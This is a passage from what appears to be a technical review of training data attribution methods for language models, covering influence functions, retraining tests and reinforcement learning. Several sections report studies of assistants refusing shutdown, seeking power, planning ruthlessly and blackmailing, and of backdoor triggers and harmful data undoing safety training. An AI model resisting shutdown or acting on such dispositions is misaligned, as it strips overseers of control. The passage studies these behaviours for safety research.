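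They also looked for the answer to each question in its top 500 documents. For the 7-billion-parameter model, they found the answer for 55% of the factual questions, but found an answer to a reasoning question only twice. For the 35-billion-parameter model, they found the answer for 30% of the factual questions and none of the reasoning questions. The top documents for slope problems often explained how to calculate a slope. Such explanations, in code or formulas, appeared in the top 100 documents for 16 of the 20 slope problems in the smaller model and for all 20 in the larger one.

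The contrast would mean little if the sample contained no answers to the reasoning questions, so Ruis and colleagues searched a random part of it for them. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic problems, they found answers to individual steps that ranked outside the top 500, but a full answer to only one problem. For the slope and equation problems, they found answers to only three such steps. The evidence that the models did not rely on available answers is therefore reasonably good for arithmetic but weak for the other two tasks.

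Relative to the information in the response, individual documents usually had less influence on reasoning than on factual answers, and their influence varied less between reasoning questions. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models put together a method from many related documents. They acknowledge that the models might instead rely on rare documents missing from the sample of 2.5 billion tokens, but consider this unlikely because the top documents are relevant, the same documents help with similar problems, and simple arithmetic should hardly require rare sources.

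In the larger model, the top documents held a bigger share of the positive influence for reasoning questions than for factual ones, although one might expect the opposite from a model that draws on general methods. For the reasoning question with the most concentrated influence, the top document was unrelated to the prompt, so noise may be responsible. Code was overrepresented among the documents with the most negative scores as well as the most positive ones, so a developer couldn't conclude from this that adding more code would improve reasoning.

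Ruis and colleagues also combined two models in the calculation, taking the responses and their gradients from a fine-tuned model and the curvature and document gradients from the pretrained one. They ignored the fine-tuning data. *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (2025) used influence functions to score fine-tuning examples by whether they raised the likelihood of correct answers. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) found that in 18 variants of the open Pythia models, literature had more influence early in pretraining and scientific and technical texts had more later. Documents that score highly on the finished model may therefore not be the ones that mattered earlier.

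Experiments that change the training data can test more directly how much procedures matter. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) found that a short first phase of training on abstract, structured data improved later pretraining on language, code and mathematics. This gives some support to the general idea that procedures matter, but the paper's "procedural" data has no ordinary meaning and doesn't resemble the worked explanations that Ruis and colleagues found. The paper also doesn't test whether removing those explanations would make a model worse at calculating slopes.

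### Imitation or planning

Grosse and colleagues used the top texts to investigate why an assistant sometimes talks like a dangerous AI. Besides the shutdown refusal, they studied the reply about gaining power and another with a ruthless plan for making paperclips. For the largest model, the top texts for these two replies were almost all articles about the catastrophic risks of powerful AI. The researchers concluded that the assistant was imitating its training texts at an abstract level. If it had planned the replies to serve some goal, they would have expected texts about complex plans to appear near the top, and they saw none.

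Grosse and colleagues call this weak evidence against planning, which seems right. They measured the log-probability of one particular reply. Articles about AI risk would make the words of such a reply more likely whether the model was imitating a character or choosing its words to achieve a goal, so both explanations predict much the same list of top-ranked texts. They also point out that if thousands of texts had contributed to a general ability to plan, each might have had too little influence to stand out. Influence functions would probably also miss how such an ability first formed.

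The slope problems make the absence of texts about planning somewhat informative, because they suggest that documents teaching a method can rank at the top when a model uses that method. But slope calculations have a short formula and a distinctive vocabulary, which planning lacks, and a model could learn planning from stories, business advice, chess commentary and computer code.

Grosse and colleagues also argued that imitation is the simpler explanation because it accounts for the replies without planning. This is reasonable for a single reply, since producing the paperclip plan requires little more than having read about paperclip maximizers. They considered sophisticated planning implausible for the models of 2023, but that judgment doesn't apply to more capable models. The argument is also weaker when a model has to take several steps in an unfamiliar situation, as in the blackmail tests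 that Kutasov and colleagues investigated.

Imitation and planning can also work together. A model might learn from fiction that an AI wants to survive, then work out how to avoid a particular shutdown. The top-ranked texts could show where the goal came from but not how the model pursues it. Researchers could separate the two by testing the model in situations where the actions familiar from stories fail and only a new plan would prevent the shutdown. The model's behavior in these tests would be better evidence about planning than any list of training texts.

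## Retraining tests in language models

Researchers have changed language models' training data and retrained the models, mostly using small models or fine-tuning, because a list of plausible texts doesn't show how a model would have behaved without them. One of the best-known negative results, however, involved very little retraining.

### Looking for examples of the expected kind

*Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* concludes that influence functions perform poorly in most settings. Its main tests check whether a method ranks training examples of the expected kind at the top. In one test, the researchers mixed 20 harmful requests and their compliant answers with 20, 60 or 230 ordinary instructions, then used LoRA to fine-tune two 7-billion-parameter chat models, Llama 2 and Mistral, on the mixture. Given a harmful response from a fine-tuned model, the method should pick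 out the harmful training examples.

Other tests measured whether a method could match a query to training examples with the same emotion, the same sentence transformation, the same type of arithmetic or the same backdoor trigger (a phrase that makes the model comply with harmful requests). The methods were gradient similarity, the iterative solver LiSSA, DataInf (a fast approximation to the influence formula) and RepSim, which compares the model's internal activations on two texts without using gradients. The table gives the percentage of Llama queries for which the top-ranked example was of the expected kind.

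| Test | Gradient similarity | LiSSA | DataInf | RepSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful data, 20 of 40 examples | 95.0 | 95.0 | 92.5 | 97.5 |
| Harmful data, 20 of 80 | 29.2 | 40.8 | 52.5 | 97.5 |
| Harmful data, 20 of 250 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 7.3 | 97.7 |
| Emotion, 5 classes | 26.7 | 27.2 | 33.2 | 88.5 |
| Sentence transformation, 10 classes | 14.0 | 15.0 | 39.0 | 100 |
| Arithmetic, 10 classes | 98.0 | 98.0 | 99.0 | 100 |
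| Backdoor, 1 trigger | 72.0 | 72.0 | 73.0 | 100 |
| Backdoor, 5 triggers | 42.6 | 42.6 | 26.0 | 100 |

When 20 of the 250 examples were harmful, picking one at random would have succeeded 8% of the time, so 0.1% is far worse than chance. Something must have pushed the benign examples to the top, possibly larger gradients, since a dot product grows with the length of both vectors. RepSim also had a weakness on Mistral. With the same mixture, its top result was harmful 96% of the time, but only 16% of its top 20 results were.

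The harmful examples did cause the change as a group. Fine-tuning on the 250 examples raised the share of harmful requests that Llama complied with from 0.24% to 90.48%, whereas benign examples alone raised it only to 0.48%. But a benign example can still make a single response more likely. For a response with numbered instructions for insider trading, DataInf's top result was an answer about recycling paper, which was also a numbered list. The recycling answer could have contributed to the response's format, which affects the log-probability, without making the model more willing to comply.

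In the one test that involved retraining on selected data, the researchers combined each method's top-ranked examples into a smaller training set and fine-tuned a new model on it. RepSim's selections produced better models on the emotion and transformation tasks, and all the methods did about equally well on arithmetic. The test measures whether the selected examples are enough to teach the task, not what would happen if they were removed from the full dataset.

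### How far the negative verdict reaches

The paper gives three explanations for the poor results. The first, discussed earlier, is that damping makes the inverse curvature matrix nearly a multiple of the identity. This fits the finding that LiSSA barely differed from gradient similarity on most tasks. The curvature correction therefore had little effect in these experiments, but a more accurate one might have had more.

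The second explanation is that it's unclear when fine-tuning has converged. RepSim's accuracy stayed high throughout training, but the accuracy of the gradient-based methods fluctuated, so their answers would depend on which checkpoint a developer used.

The third claim is that changes in parameters don't reflect changes in behavior. Fine-tuning Llama on harmful data and on benign data moved its parameters by the same distance, 0.13, but only the harmful data undid its safety training. This shows that distance is a poor guide to behavior, but influence scores don't measure distance. They reflect only the part of the parameter change that affects the quantity being measured.

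Every experiment used LoRA and none used EK-FAC, so the results don't show whether influence functions work on language models generally. However, EK-FAC may not have done better. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) used LoRA to fine-tune the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2B on instructions. They deleted random 1% subsets of the data and found that EK-FAC and TRAK predicted the resulting losses no better than guessing. Their own method, which differentiates through the whole training run, made predictions that had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the actual losses. The effects of the data were therefore predictable under LoRA, but the methods that used only finished models failed to predict them.

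### Predicting the effect of random subsets

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) directly compares predictions with the results of retraining. To calculate it, Li and colleagues trained five GPT-2 small models (124 million parameters) on each of 100 random halves of WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They averaged the outputs for each half to reduce noise. Quirke and colleagues tested different methods on fine-tuned GPT-2 models.

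| Method | LDS, Li and colleagues | LDS, Quirke and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| RepSim | 0.010 | – |
| Gradient similarity (compressed) | 0.058 | – |
| TrackStar | 0.262 | 0.184 |
| LoGra | 0.312 | – |
| LoRIF | 0.343 | – |
| EK-FAC | 0.394 | 0.257 |
| SOURCE | – | 0.387 |
| MAGIC | – | 0.983 |

The two columns aren't directly comparable, because the training setups differed and only Li and colleagues averaged over several models per subset. But EK-FAC beat TrackStar in both studies. Heo and colleagues also found that EK-FAC performed best of the tested methods that scale to large models. They used a smaller Wikipedia dataset and 100 sets of retraining results released with Kronfluence, a software library for EK-FAC.

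Using curvature made a large difference in these tests. LoGra, which uses it, scored about five times higher than the gradient-similarity method, which compressed the gradients to the same size but did not use curvature.

RepSim went from best to worst, which suggests that comparing activations works well for finding examples of the same kind but poorly for predicting the results of retraining, at least here. The comparison is somewhat unfair to RepSim because it used only the activations at the last token of each 512-token passage, which may contain little information about the passage. Still, a method that reliably finds harmful examples may not help predict how a model would behave if trained without them.

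### What the scores mean for someone removing data

If predicted and actual outcomes follow a joint normal distribution, an LDS can be converted into the chance of ranking two random subsets correctly. EK-FAC's LDS of 0.394 corresponds to about 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. Gradient similarity's 0.058 corresponds to 52%, and MAGIC's 0.983 to 94%.

Developers usually want to remove the examples at the top of a ranking, where the differences in influence are much larger than between random halves of a dataset. Li and colleagues tested such removals with ten queries on the full WikiText-103 dataset, divided into 232,585 passages. For each query, they removed the highest- or lowest-scoring passages and retrained the model with three seeds. The table shows the average change in perplexity on the query for LoRIF's rankings. Higher perplexity means that the model predicts the text less well.

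| Passages removed | Highest-scoring removed | Lowest-scoring removed |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | +0.87 | −0.07 |
| 1% | +2.87 | −0.68 |
| 10% | +7.87 | −2.65 |
| 25% | +13.11 | −4.25 |

The experiment had no random baseline, and removing data also shortened training. But equally large removals from the two ends of the ranking had opposite effects, so lost data and shorter training can't explain the whole result. Removing the 128 top-ranked passages raised perplexity by about 0.0068 per passage, roughly 30 times the per-passage average when a quarter of the dataset was removed.

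A method can therefore have a modest LDS and still find data worth removing. Small differences in LDS also seem to matter little for finding such data. LoRIF scored 0.343 and LoGra 0.312, but when Li and colleagues removed the highest-scoring passages, the two methods differed clearly only at 25% removal.

Heo and colleagues got similar results with smaller removals. They added up each training passage's influence on 50 validation passages, then removed the 50 to 300 highest-scoring ones and retrained GPT-2 with five seeds. Removing the passages selected by their one-bit method raised perplexity more than removing those selected by the other compression methods.

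All these tests measured how well a model predicts encyclopedia text. A disposition may depend on less common features of the data, and a developer who wants to remove it also has to avoid damaging the model's other behavior. High perplexity on the query would show that the removal had an effect, but not whether the model had lost only the unwanted behavior.

### Leaving out one passage at a time

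Li and colleagues also ran a leave-one-out test designed to reduce the noise that made such tests hard to interpret in image networks. They took 1,024 passages from WikiText-103 and chose 50 at random before computing any influence scores. For each of 50 seeds, they trained GPT-2 small once on all the passages and then 50 more times, leaving out a different one of the chosen passages each time, for 2,550 runs in total. Runs with the same seed shared their initial weights and batches. When they deleted a passage, they left its batch one passage short, so every later batch stayed the same.

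The researchers measured the change in loss on 487 validation passages and averaged it over the seeds. They also averaged the influence scores from the 50 models trained on all the data. LoRIF's scores had a mean rank correlation of 0.397 with the measured changes in loss, and LoGra's had 0.365.

Noise limits how high the correlation can be, and averaging over seeds raises that limit. If the noise in one matched comparison has three times the standard deviation of the true effects, the limit is about 0.32 for one seed and 0.92 for an average over 50. Li and colleagues don't give the correlation for a single seed, so it's unclear how much averaging helped in practice.

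The result supports the view of Mlodozeniec and colleagues that influence functions can predict average leave-one-out effects even when single runs are noisy. Encouragingly, the test used randomly chosen passages, not just those with extreme scores. But a correlation of 0.4 leaves most of the variation unexplained. The confidence intervals, about 0.012 either way, account only for the choice of queries, so a different set of 50 deleted passages might give a noticeably different correlation. A developer investigating one existing model also wouldn't have 50 versions of it to average scores over.

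### Following the whole training run

"Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation" introduces SOURCE, a method that divides training into a few segments to avoid differentiating through every training step. It treats the curvature and each example's gradient as constant within each segment.

For one direction in parameter space with curvature h, K steps of size η change the derivative r of the parameters as follows, where g is the example's gradient:

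r_end = (1 − ηh)ᴷ r_start − [1 − (1 − ηh)ᴷ] g/h

The first term is what remains of the effect from earlier segments, and the second is the effect added by the current segment. With high curvature and enough steps, the first term vanishes and the second approaches −g/h, the ordinary influence function. With very low curvature, the second term is about −ηKg, so the effect keeps growing with the number of steps. SOURCE can therefore account for training that stops before it converges.

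MAGIC computes the derivative exactly. The developer first fixes every source of randomness, including the initial weights and the order of the data, and gives each example a weight wᵢ of 1. Setting the weight to 0 would remove the example. With plain gradient descent, a training step on batch Bₜ is

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η Σ wᵢ ∇L(zᵢ, θₜ), summed over the examples in Bₜ

After training, MAGIC works backwards from the last step to the first:

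1. Start with Δ = ∇f(θ_T), the gradient of the measurement at the final parameters θ_T.
2. For each example in the last batch, add −η ∇L(zᵢ, θₜ)ᵀΔ to its score, using the parameters from before the step.
3. Replace Δ with (I − ηHₜ)Δ, where Hₜ is the Hessian of the batch's total loss. Δ then shows how a small parameter change before the step would affect the final measurement.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the previous batch until reaching the start of training.

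For Adam, the optimizer commonly used for language models, the same procedure also tracks the optimizer's running averages. No step requires inverting a curvature matrix.

A model with one parameter, θ, illustrates the method. θ starts at 0, and the loss is ½(θ − z)², as in the four-number example. With a step size of ½, the model trains first on the number 6, which moves θ to 3, and then on 2, which moves θ to 2.5. If the measurement is θ itself, Δ starts at 1. The score for the 2 is −½ × (3 − 2) × 1 = −0.5. Working back through the step on the 2 halves Δ, so the score for the 6 is −½ × (0 − 6) × ½ = 1.5.

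Removing an example should change θ by minus its score, and here that prediction is exactly right for each example. Training ends at 1 without the 6, a change of −1.5, and at 3 without the 2, a change of +0.5. Adding the scores predicts a change of −1 if both are removed, but θ would then stay at 0, a change of −2.5. The sum is wrong because the scores, though exact derivatives, can't capture how the two examples interact.

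### When near-exact predictions are possible

Besides the result on Gemma-2B, Ilyas and Engstrom found that MAGIC predicted nearly perfectly how removing a random 1% of the training data would affect a small image network and GPT-2. Its predictions were about the right size, whereas those of EK-FAC and TRAK were wrong by orders of magnitude. Quirke and colleagues' LDS of 0.983 on GPT-2 provides independent support. MAGIC's accuracy fell when Ilyas and Engstrom removed larger subsets, up to 20% of the data, as expected of a first-order estimate.

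These results show that the effect of small data changes can be predictable even where estimates from the finished model fail. Much of the information those estimates lack is in how the model changed during training. Attribution is possible even though networks have many minima and training stops early.

However, MAGIC predicts how a change to the training data would have affected one particular run, with the same initial weights and data order. This includes effects that might disappear with another seed. EK-FAC ignores data order, and this difference probably accounts for part of the gap. A developer who plans to retrain with a new seed needs the average effect across seeds. MAGIC could estimate that by averaging over several runs, but this would multiply the compute required.

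The training procedure also has to be smooth, meaning that a small change in the weights wᵢ should not drastically change the derivative. If doubling a tiny weight change has a completely different effect from the original change, no additive score will be useful. Ilyas and Engstrom say many standard training procedures aren't smooth and finding a smooth version can take work. To avoid this problem, they often train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but MAGIC then can't attribute anything to the data from those steps.

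MAGIC needs the intermediate states in reverse order, but storing all of them would take too much space, so it stores a few and recomputes the rest. Each query takes about three to five times as much compute as training the model, so 50 separate queries would take as much compute as 150 to 250 training runs. This is less of a problem for dispositions, because a developer can average many prompts into one measurement and run the backward pass once. For a single query on the image network, EK-FAC and TRAK were 20 to 100 times slower than MAGIC. But MAGIC requires control of the training run, so outside researchers who have only a model's final weights can't apply it to pretraining.

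### How well the tail-patch test stands in for retraining

*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) compares retraining with the tail-patch test, which takes one more training step on the top-ranked examples. The paper's attribution method tunes one copy of the model to make a generated text more likely and another to make it less likely, then ranks training passages by how much their loss differs between the two copies.

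One study trained a GPT-2-style model from scratch on 2 million tokens of literature. For four generated texts, it removed the 20, 50 or 100 passages that each of four methods ranked highest, then retrained the model. Removing the passages chosen by the study's own method consistently raised the loss on the generated texts the most. That method also had the highest tail-patch score for the top 20 passages: 471%, compared with 258% for a text-embedding search, 104% for BM25, 61% for TrackStar and 43% for random passages.

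The agreement is encouraging, but four texts and four methods are too few to establish how reliable the test is. If the two tests were unrelated, the same method would still come first in both about one time in four. Berdoz and colleagues also scored the absolute change in probability, so a passage that makes the text less likely counts as influential too. Removing such a passage should lower the loss, so this score and the retraining result measure partly different things.

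Li and colleagues found that tail-patch scores rose almost linearly with the LDS across many configurations of attribution methods on GPT-2. The exception was RepSim, the only method compared that didn't use gradients. The tail-patch test therefore seems suitable for choosing between versions of gradient-based attribution, such as those with different levels of compression. It may be misleading when comparing gradient-based methods with text search or RepSim, because the test's training step follows a gradient and could favor methods that rank examples by gradients.

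### The largest tests

Li and colleagues applied the tail-patch test to Apertus-70B and its 3.8 million fine-tuning examples. LoRIF scored 0.39% and LoGra 0.18%. They had to choose the learning rate by hand because the original settings assume very large batches, so the comparison between methods is more informative than either score on its own. For models of up to 32 billion parameters, Heo and colleagues measured only agreement with EK-FAC. Neither result shows how removing the data would change these models.

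Gemma-2B seems to be the largest language model for which predicted and actual losses have been compared across many retrained models, with random removals from its fine-tuning data. Quirke and colleagues used a larger model, with 7 billion parameters, in their biosecurity experiment, but they tested only one targeted removal and one random one. They fine-tuned with LoRA, computed influence scores with MAGIC, and removed about 13 million of the 130 million fine-tuning tokens each time. The targeted removal did far more damage, so the ranking identified important tokens, but they don't report how large a rise in loss the scores had predicted.

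That experiment changed only the fine-tuning data. To test attribution for a disposition learned in pretraining, researchers would have to remove the suspected sources from the pretraining corpus and retrain the model from scratch. The retraining tests described here involved doing this only for small models.

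## Influence across training stages and in reinforcement learning

The influence formula assumes one dataset and one final model, but developers train an assistant in several stages. They first pretrain it on a large corpus. They usually then apply supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example responses, followed by preference training on comparisons between responses and reinforcement learning on responses the model generates. A habit of flattering users could start in any stage, and a later stage could strengthen or suppress it. Neither Grosse and colleagues nor Ruis and colleagues modeled how fine-tuning changed the effects of pretraining texts.

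### Carrying influence through fine-tuning

A pretraining text can affect a fine-tuned model only through the parameters from which fine-tuning started. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization*, estimate this effect by assuming that fine-tuning stays close to its starting point. If θ_pt are the pretrained parameters and L_ft is the fine-tuning loss, they treat the fine-tuned parameters as

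θ_ft = argmin over θ of [ L_ft(θ) + (α/2)‖θ − θ_pt‖² ]

Giving a pretraining text z extra weight ε moves θ_pt, and the penalty pulls θ_ft after it. At the minimum, ∇L_ft(θ_ft) + α(θ_ft − θ_pt) = 0. Differentiating with respect to ε gives

dθ_ft/dε = α (H_ft + αI)⁻¹ dθ_pt/dε

Here H_ft is the Hessian of the fine-tuning loss, and dθ_pt/dε is the ordinary influence of z on the pretrained parameters. The formula therefore contains an inverse curvature matrix for each stage, and Bao and colleagues approximate both with EK-FAC.

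Fine-tuning preserves a fraction α/(h + α) of a pretraining text's original effect in any parameter direction where the fine-tuning loss has curvature h. With α = 10⁻⁴, the highest value that Bao and colleagues considered, about 1% of the effect remains where h is 0.01 and about 99% where h is 10⁻⁶. A pretraining text therefore influences the assistant mainly through directions that the fine-tuning data barely constrain.

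Developers don't normally train with this penalty, and Bao and colleagues added it to the formula afterwards. To justify it, they compared two pretrained models, BLOOM-560m and Pythia-2.8b, with their fine-tuned versions. Fine-tuning moved the weights by at most 8% of their norm, and the penalty would have added only 0.0184 and 0.0047 to final losses of 1.61 and 0.82. These figures show that the weights stayed close to their pretrained values, but not that they ended up where training with the penalty would have put them. The choice of α also matters. Where h is 10⁻⁴, lowering α from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁵ cuts the surviving share from 50% to 9%.

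SOURCE, the segment-based method described earlier, doesn't need this constant because it calculates the surviving share from the learning rate and the number of steps. Bao and colleagues consider SOURCE well suited to training in several stages, but they had no implementation of it and so couldn't compare the two methods.

One experiment tested whether the method could find sentences stating a fact that BLOOMZ-560m, the fine-tuned version of BLOOM-560m, was asked about. With damping of 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁸, the method beat BM25, activation similarity and an influence function that used only the fine-tuned model. With damping of 10⁻⁴, both influence functions did about as well as a plain dot product of gradients. Even the best results were far from perfect. A developer investigating a disposition would also lack known answers to use when choosing the damping.

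This test measured retrieval and did not retrain the model. Bao and colleagues found that 96.81% of the answers, such as place names, appeared in BLOOM's pretraining data, but a place name can appear without the fact in question. The results therefore show that relevant sentences tend to score higher, but they don't show that those sentences caused the model's answers.

In a case study, dolly-v2-3b, the fine-tuned version of Pythia-2.8b, answered that fortune cookies originated in China. The Wikipedia article ranked most influential said that they are not a Chinese tradition and that bakers in Kyoto made a similar cookie in the 19th century. The article contradicts the answer but may still have strengthened the association between fortune cookies and China. The article's relevance is weak evidence that the method works, because Bao and colleagues had already narrowed the candidates to texts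 similar in meaning to the query.

### Influence that changes during training

An example's influence can also change within a single stage. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied a two-layer linear network that learned the features of eight plants and animals over 10,000 passes through the data. The network first learned to separate animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and finally dogs from cats.

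One experiment tested when a dog example affected what a network learned about a cat by removing the dog for 100 passes at a time, at different points in training. Removing the dog harmed learning about the cat most around pass 3,000 and helped it most around pass 6,000. The dog example helps while the network is learning features that the two animals share, but interferes once the network has to tell them apart. For a sparrow, which shares fewer features with the dog, the critical period came earlier.

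Lee and colleagues explain such changes with the Bayesian influence function, which uses the covariance between losses across nearby parameter settings. Suppose that the model is moving from one way of solving the task to another, and that the old solution has probability p. The covariance between the losses on examples i and j is then

Cov(Lᵢ, Lⱼ) = average covariance within each solution + p(1 − p) Δᵢ Δⱼ

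where Δᵢ and Δⱼ are the differences in average loss between the two solutions. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 halfway through the transition but only 0.0475 when one solution has a probability of 95%, so influence can peak during a transition. If the new solution lowers the loss on one example and raises it on the other, the last term makes the examples work against each other, which can reverse the sign of the influence.

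This account treats training as Bayesian learning, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the connection to ordinary gradient descent is unproven. They also chose the sampler settings for their main comparison by how well the results matched retraining. But the retraining experiments and a separate analysis of the linear network showed the same changes in influence, so the pattern doesn't depend on the sampler.

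In Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million parameters, opening brackets initially helped the model learn about closing brackets, and vice versa, but this effect soon reversed. Lee and colleagues also tracked induction, the ability to continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. Influence between tokens in such patterns grew until about training step 30,000 and then declined.

A training experiment provides stronger evidence that timing matters. Lee and colleagues trained a 3-million-parameter transformer several times with the same initial weights and data order, multiplying the loss on induction tokens by four during a different 500-step window in each run. When they did this after step 4,000, the model developed induction as early as step 5,000, compared with about step 7,000 in the unmodified run. In the earliest windows, the extra weight delayed induction or prevented it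 from forming properly. The timing of these effects might differ with other initial weights.

### What a final score can miss

A score computed at the last checkpoint can't represent this history. In Lee and colleagues' formula for the linear network, an example's influence on a query's loss includes the network's remaining error on the query as a factor. Once the network has learned all eight items, that error is close to zero, and so is the dog's influence on the cat. A developer who computed scores only for the finished network would conclude that the dog had little effect on how the network learned the cat.

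Following the whole training run partly solves this, but contributions from different stages can cancel. If an example raises a measurement by 3 early in training and lowers it by 3 later, its total score is zero. Lee and colleagues point out that the total may still accurately describe the example's overall effect. A developer can use the total to decide whether to delete the example from the whole run, but needs the separate contributions to decide when to introduce it. MAGIC calculates its scores step by step, so it could keep these contributions separate instead of adding them up.

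### Preference data

Influence functions are fairly easy to apply to preference training when developers collect the comparisons of responses beforehand, because the dataset is then fixed. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) applies them to reward models, which learn to score responses from people's comparisons. It estimates each comparison's effect on the reward model's validation loss. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) adapts a gradient-similarity method to direct preference optimization, which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

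Attributing a reward model's scores to its training data does not show how a language model will behave after training against that reward model. A comparison in the reward model's training data could greatly change the scores of responses that the language model never produces, or slightly change the score of a habit that training then reinforces thousands of times.

### The feedback problem in reinforcement learning

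In the kind of reinforcement learning these studies consider, the current model (the policy) generates a batch of attempts at its task (rollouts). Training makes the rollouts with better-than-expected rewards more likely, and the updated policy generates the next batch. Removing one rollout changes the policy and therefore all later rollouts, so there is no fixed dataset from which to delete an example.

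Removing one rewarded reply can have a growing effect even if its direct effect on the parameters is small. Suppose half of a model's replies flatter the user, and the removal lowers this share to 49%. The next round of 1,000 replies would include about ten fewer flattering ones, so training would reinforce flattery about ten fewer times, which could lower the share again.

*A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) avoids the problem by measuring influence within a single round, but short-term and long-term effects can differ. In *RL-IF*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) found training samples in LunarLander, a spacecraft-landing simulation, that looked harmful within one round but improved the policy over several.

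Their own method estimates the effect of removing a sample z on the policy at the end of several rounds. The initial change in the parameters is Δ = (η/b)∇L(z, θ), where b is the batch size. In every later round, each training step updates it as follows:

Δ_new = (I − ηH)Δ + BΔ₀

The first term carries the change through the optimization, much as MAGIC does, with H now the batch's average Hessian. The second term accounts for the new rollouts. Δ₀ is the change in the policy at the start of the round, when it generated them, and

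B = −(η/b) Σ ∇L(x, θ) ∇log P(x)ᵀ, summed over the samples x in the batch

The product of ∇log P(x) and Δ₀ estimates how much more or less likely the changed policy is to produce x. Multiplying this product by ∇L(x, θ) estimates how that change in likelihood affects training. Liu and colleagues also tested a version that takes less compute because it omits the second term.

The experiments compared both versions with TracIn, used here as a gradient dot product that ignores how effects develop over later steps. For FrozenLake, a game about crossing a grid of ice, they estimated the effects of single deletions from 256 retraining runs. For two simulated walking robots, Ant and HalfCheetah, they removed random groups of 4,096 samples and calculated the linear datamodeling score (LDS). All tests covered two training rounds, and the retrained policies generated new rollouts. The table gives averages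 and standard errors.

| Test | TracIn | RL-IF without new-rollout term | Full RL-IF |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake, correlation with single deletions | 0.538 ± 0.165 | 0.461 ± 0.161 | 0.687 ± 0.041 |
| Ant, LDS | 0.055 ± 0.102 | 0.191 ± 0.037 | 0.192 ± 0.033 |
| HalfCheetah, LDS | 0.138 ± 0.037 | 0.218 ± 0.027 | 0.218 ± 0.026 |

On FrozenLake, the full method leads TracIn by 0.15, but the standard error of the difference would be about 0.17 if the two estimates were independent, so the full method may have no real advantage. It also came first or tied for first in the other tests, which makes an advantage more likely. Its LDS on the robots is still low. Under the conversion used earlier for GPT-2, that LDS means ranking two random removals correctly about 56% or 57% of the time.

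The new-rollout term made almost no difference for the robots. Liu and colleagues prove that its relative contribution can grow roughly with the logarithm of the number of rounds, but the proof requires a learning rate inversely proportional to the number of rounds since the deletion. The learning rate was 50 times higher in FrozenLake, where the term seemed to help, than in the robot experiments. Two rounds also leave little time for feedback to build up, so these tests can't show that its effect is negligible over hundreds of rounds.

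### Language-model experiments

Liu and colleagues also applied the version that needs less computation to GPT-Neo, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, while using reinforcement learning to make its text less toxic. They trained for two rounds, scored the samples, then went back to the start of those rounds and trained again without the 10% that looked most harmful. This reduced toxicity more than three times as fast as standard training and more than twice as fast as filtering with single-round scores, despite the extra computation. A separate classifier measured the toxicity, so the gain wasn't specific to the classifier that supplied the reward.

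The scores were useful for training, but the experiment didn't compare predicted effects with the results of individual deletions. It also didn't include a run with randomly filtered data, which would have shown how much of the gain came from the scores. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) similarly reports that filtering rollouts by approximate attribution improved language models' performance on reasoning tasks.

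Even accurate rollout scores may not show a developer what to change. A new training run would generate different rollouts, so deleting the old ones wouldn't fix anything. In the goblin case, the scores might have identified many rewarded replies with creature words, but OpenAI's staff had to find the reward that favored them. For a disposition learned through reinforcement learning, scoring prompts, tasks or parts of the reward would often be more useful, because the developer can change those before training again.

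All these settings are very small compared with the training of deployed assistants. The GPT-Neo run generated fewer than 600,000 tokens (300 batches of 64 continuations, each 30 tokens long) and used LoRA to train only a small set of added parameters. Developers now train much larger models on long chains of reasoning and tool use, where a reward may depend on thousands of tokens.

None of these experiments followed a text from pretraining through SFT, preference training and reinforcement learning. Researchers could do this with a small model by adding a known group of documents to its pretraining corpus, then running every stage with and without them. They would need several seeds, and the later stages would have to generate new rollouts in every run. Comparing the final behavior with attribution scores fixed beforehand would show whether attribution still works after all these stages.

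## Choosing and filtering data by influence to improve a model

Some developers use attribution scores to choose training data. They score a pool of candidate examples, train a model on the highest-scoring ones, and evaluate it. This tests attribution prospectively, because developers compute the scores before the training run and the evaluation can show that the scores were wrong. By contrast, people who read top-ranked texts to explain a model's behavior already know what that behavior is.

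### Why selection is a weak test

Selection can succeed even if most individual scores are inaccurate, because the chosen examples only have to be better on average. Suppose the scores have a correlation of 0.1 with the examples' true effects, and both are normally distributed. The true effects of the top-scoring 5% would then average 0.2 standard deviations above the pool's mean. About 42% of the chosen examples would still be less useful than the average example in the pool. But if a developer chose 10,000 examples, their average effect would reliably be better than that of a random selection, and the model would probably improve.

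A score could reach such a correlation without measuring influence. If the pool contains spam or badly formatted answers, any score that ranks them low will improve the model, and so will a score that ranks text on the target topic high. Beating random selection doesn't rule out these explanations.

A failed selection is also weak evidence that the scores are inaccurate. The top examples may duplicate one another, as happened in the small image networks where selection by influence left out whole classes. The scores may also correctly predict a lower loss on the target examples even though the model's answers don't improve.

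### LESS

The best-known selection method of this kind comes from Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*. It chooses fine-tuning data for a particular skill, given a handful of examples of that skill. The idea is that one small gradient step on a training example z changes the loss on a target example q by about

−η ∇L(q, θ)ᵀ ∇L(z, θ)

where η is the step size. Examples whose gradients point in the same direction as the target's gradient should therefore be the most useful. LESS works as follows:

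1. Fine-tune the model on a random 5% of the pool for four passes, using LoRA, and save a checkpoint after each pass.
2. At each checkpoint, compute the parameter update that every candidate example would cause, and compress it to 8,192 numbers with a random projection.
3. Compute the gradients of the few target examples, average them within each subtask (such as one school subject), and compress them in the same way.
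4. Score each candidate by how similar its updates are to the target gradients, take its highest score on any subtask, and keep the top 5% of the pool.
5. Train the final model on the selected examples.

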